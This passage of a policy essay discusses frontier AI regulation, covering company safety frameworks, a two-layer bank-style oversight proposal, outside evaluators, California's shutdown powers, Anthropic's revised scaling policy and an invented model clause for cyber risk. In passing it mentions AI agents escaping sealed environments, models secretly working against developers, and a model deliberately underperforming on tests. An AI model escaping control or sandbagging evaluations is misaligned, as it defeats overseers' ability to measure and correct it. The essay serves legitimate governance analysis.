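Few companies came close to this standard. Stelling and colleagues judged twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for actions as serious as pausing development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could close much of the gap without new science.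 The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

### A two-layer system modelled on bank regulation

Mehta's July 2026 proposal combines reports and scores for models that companies use internally. In the first layer, company staff, outside testers and government evaluators send reports of dangerous abilities, security failures or deceptive behaviour to a government clearinghouse. Officials there pass each report to a standing group of experts on that kind of danger, who have agreed in advance how to respond. The officials can also look for patterns across companies, such as the same trick getting past two developers' safeguards in the same period.

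The second layer uses three scores to set how strict a model's controls must be. The first, "effective compute-at-risk", is a product:

> compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach each run from 0 to 1. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP might have an autonomy of 0.8 but a reach of 0.01 because it runs in a sealed environment. Its score would be 8 × 10^23. If the company connected it to enough other systems to raise its reach to 0.5, the score would rise fiftyfold.

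Multiplying has its own flaw, since one factor near zero makes the product small even when the others are large. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that the company had meant to seal, so that minimum should probably be well above zero.

The second score counts the hours experts have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and those with better access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with full access counts as much as five hours with an ordinary user's access. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with high compute-at-risk, few testing hours or erratic behaviour needs stricter controls, such as more isolation, more audits or slower deployment.

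The lines would also move, tightening when capabilities across the industry were rising quickly and relaxing when progress slowed. A published index of recent growth would guide the regulator, who could depart from it but would have to explain each decision in public. A single alarming test result could tighten a company's controls at once, regardless of the index. Mehta argues that developers would find it harder to stay just under a moving line, and that a system that sometimes relaxes is more likely to survive a change of government.

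Relaxing the lines is the hardest part to defend, because a slow year for AI progress doesn't make existing models less dangerous. The relative scales have a similar flaw. Autonomy is measured against the most autonomous system so far, so a model's score falls when a rival releases a more autonomous one, even though the model hasn't changed.

Mehta also objects that AI capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check, that no central bank could step in after a failure, and that the ratios could give false assurance by looking more rigorous than they are. Officials could also abuse the clearinghouse to spy on companies or punish them, so Mehta would limit by law how they use the reports and make the system expire unless legislators renew it.

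Even if an AI rule borrows nothing else from bank regulation, a floor on self-assessed risk would be useful. Under the latest Basel rules, a bank that uses its own risk model can't report risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of the figure a standard method gives. If a developer rated its AI model's risk at 40 and a standard table gave 100, a similar floor would put the official figure at 72.5. The developer could still benefit from knowing its model better than the regulator does, but the floor would limit that benefit.

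### Who measures and who decides

A company usually supplies both measures under its own policy. In the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic judges whether each condition holds, so it supplies both measures for this rule.

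Paying an outside evaluator helps, but the evaluator may want to be hired again. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims still depend on tests run by the companies or by assessors they choose. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators.

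*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on AI risk. People who distrust an evaluator will also distrust a rule that relies on it alone, which is another reason to use two evaluators with different backgrounds.

Even an independent evaluator can't find much without access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. It says the best current assessments still lack features standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information.

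In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work inside the company. They can examine unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on the assessment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people there for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

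Those are fairly good terms for publishing bad news, but they give less access than OpenAI had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that this kind of work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have now agreed with the White House to hire their own external auditors by 31 December.

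The rule has to give someone the power to act on a bad result, and that person shouldn't work for the company, because finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also describes her group's worry that audit rules could protect large companies from smaller competitors.

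### Public agencies and courts

Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules. It adds that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and fuller incident reports. One of the report's co-authors has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests how hard it will be to staff an agency with experts who have no ties to the industry.

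So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to address opponents' concerns. They also took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

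In November 2026 the state's expert panel recommended going much further. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke their licences. The panel also asks the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, which would remove most of the "soft pressure" that Saurous described. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

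The panel would also let officials shut a model down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it.

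Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, a judge rules before any shutdown, so the model stays in use while the government argues its case. California puts the shutdown first, which suits a fast-moving danger much better but makes a mistaken or political shutdown more harmful, because the company suffers the loss before anyone has reviewed the evidence.

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes California's proposal and the SAFE AI Act for setting no measurable threshold. The SAFE AI Act is a federal outline that includes emergency powers against "serious and immediate danger". An emergency power probably needs some room for judgement, since nobody can list every emergency in advance. But a drafter can still name a few events that always count as emergencies, such as a model taking control of its developer's systems.

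The European Union lets scientists make the first decision. The AI Act's panel of 60 independent experts can issue a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the alert activates the European Commission's power to investigate. Experts can respond to dangers that no test was designed to detect, and an investigation is mild enough that some false alarms are acceptable.

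### Exceptions for what competitors do

A trigger with a good measure and an honest judge can still fail if the company is allowed to ignore it. The usual excuse is that a competitor is doing the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to their rivals', which could lower standards across the industry.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cases where a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The February 2026 version dropped the pledge to pause.

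Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, if careful companies stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Second, ambiguous test results were weak grounds for asking governments and rivals to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards, since a RAND report had described security against the most capable foreign intelligence services as "currently not possible".

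Critics reply that the old promise was valuable because keeping it meant giving something up. GovAI argues that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report of unacceptable risk won't have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects on grounds of trust, because the company abandoned commitments that people had taken seriously. Karnofsky answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed for revision, particularly if other developers didn't make similar commitments. A commenter there pointed out that Karnofsky's 2024 description of if-then commitments had promised delays "if needed", without mentioning rivals.

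GovAI eventually took a more favourable view, because it prefers an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a line. I find the argument about competitors convincing as a case for a law binding all of them. The argument about ambiguous tests is weaker, since a warning band and an outside judge would deal with most of that problem without dropping the pause.

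Under the new policy, Anthropic would still delay if it had a clear lead over every competitor, or if it had strong evidence that all its competitors can show they have contained the risk. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds, but a public agency that inspected every developer would be able to tell.

### Rewriting the line as it gets closer

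A company can also keep its trigger but change the conditions that set it off. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin, and turned its threshold for models that can replicate themselves into a checkpoint for further study. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter security standard, it narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. In 2026 it removed the earlier of its two thresholds for AI research, which a model would have crossed by doing the work of a junior researcher.

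Anthropic explained most of these changes, and some of the explanations are good. For example, its staff had found that testing every three months left them too little time to improve the tests. But a company that wanted to avoid its own rule would give similar reasons, and outsiders can't easily tell which explanations are sincere. A fixed review date helps because it separates the decision about the threshold from the decision about a particular model.

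Companies sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it. In late November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive wrote that if the company came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop", according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But nobody outside the company could have required the delay, and the promise to stop didn't specify a measure for deciding when to do so.

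### A model clause

The clause below, including its numbers, is invented. It covers the risk that a model helps someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or carries one out itself.

| Text of the clause | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| This rule covers every model whose training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, including models that only the developer's staff use. | Compute is the cheap first filter. The break-outs of 2026 involved models in testing, so a rule that began at release would have come too late. |
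| The agency assigns two licensed testers to each model and pays them from a levy on all covered developers. The developer must give them full access. | The developer can't pick a lenient tester or stop paying a strict one. |
| Each tester runs version 1 of the named hacking test when training ends and every three months afterwards. The higher of the two results counts, and each result is the top of its 95 percent margin. | Counting the higher result makes this an "either" rule. On a test with 200 tasks, a model would reach 50 percent by completing 87. |
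| At 30 percent, the developer must notify the agency within seven days and start building the listed safeguards. | This is the warning band. If scores rise by 5 points a month, it gives four months' notice. |
| At 50 percent, the agency opens a review. The developer may not release the model, or keep it on sale, until outside attackers fail to get past its safeguards in at least 95 percent of attempts. | The score opens a review and doesn't ban the model. The second number pairs the danger with a safeguard that testers can measure. |
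| If a covered model enters another organisation's systems without permission, or takes control of its developer's own, the developer must report it within 48 hours. The agency then starts the review at once, whatever the score. It may order the least restrictive step that contains the danger, and the order stands while a court hears any appeal. | An incident can reveal what the tests missed. Nobody has to prove harm or the model's intentions first. |
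| If attacks that the agency traces to covered models cause more than $500 million of damage in a year, both lines fall by 10 points. A period without attacks is not a reason to raise them. | Real damage suggests that the lines were too high. Quiet years prove little, because a disaster with a 10 percent chance each year will fail to happen in five years running 59 percent of the time. |
| A competitor's conduct does not excuse a developer from this rule. | The law binds every developer it covers, so the main argument for an exception no longer applies at home. |
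| The agency reviews the test and both lines every 1 March and publishes its reasons. It may raise a line only at that review, and the change does not apply to models already in testing. If it misses the date, the lines stay where they are. | Nobody can move the line to let a particular model through. |

Developers would object that the rule can delay a useful model that has never hurt anyone, and that foreign competitors wouldn't have to wait. They would also dislike giving two outside groups full access to their most valuable secrets. Smaller developers would add that the levy and the testing favor companies that can afford them. The drafter could respond by scaling the levy to revenue.

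People who worry most about catastrophe would say that the rule lets training continue at any score. A developer could keep using a very dangerous model internally unless an incident occurred. They might want a third line, at perhaps 70 percent, that also stopped internal use. They would also point out that a model could deliberately do badly on the test and both testers could miss this for the same reason.

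People who distrust expert scores would object to holding back a product because of a test result. The clause gives them only part of what they want, since observed harm can tighten the rule but isn't needed to trigger it. Waiting for harm would be reasonable for small frauds but much harder to defend for an attack that could shut down hospitals across a country.

Civil libertarians might worry most that the agency could use an emergency order against a company that had displeased the government. A time limit on each order and a quick hearing would reduce that danger, though a judge would still review the shutdown only after it had happened.

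The ban on raising lines because of quiet years would probably draw the most criticism, because it seems to let the rule become stricter but never looser. The agency can still raise a line at the March review if it has direct evidence that the line is too low. For example, testers could find that skilled attackers using models that scored 50 percent were no better at breaking into replica hospital networks than skilled attackers without them.
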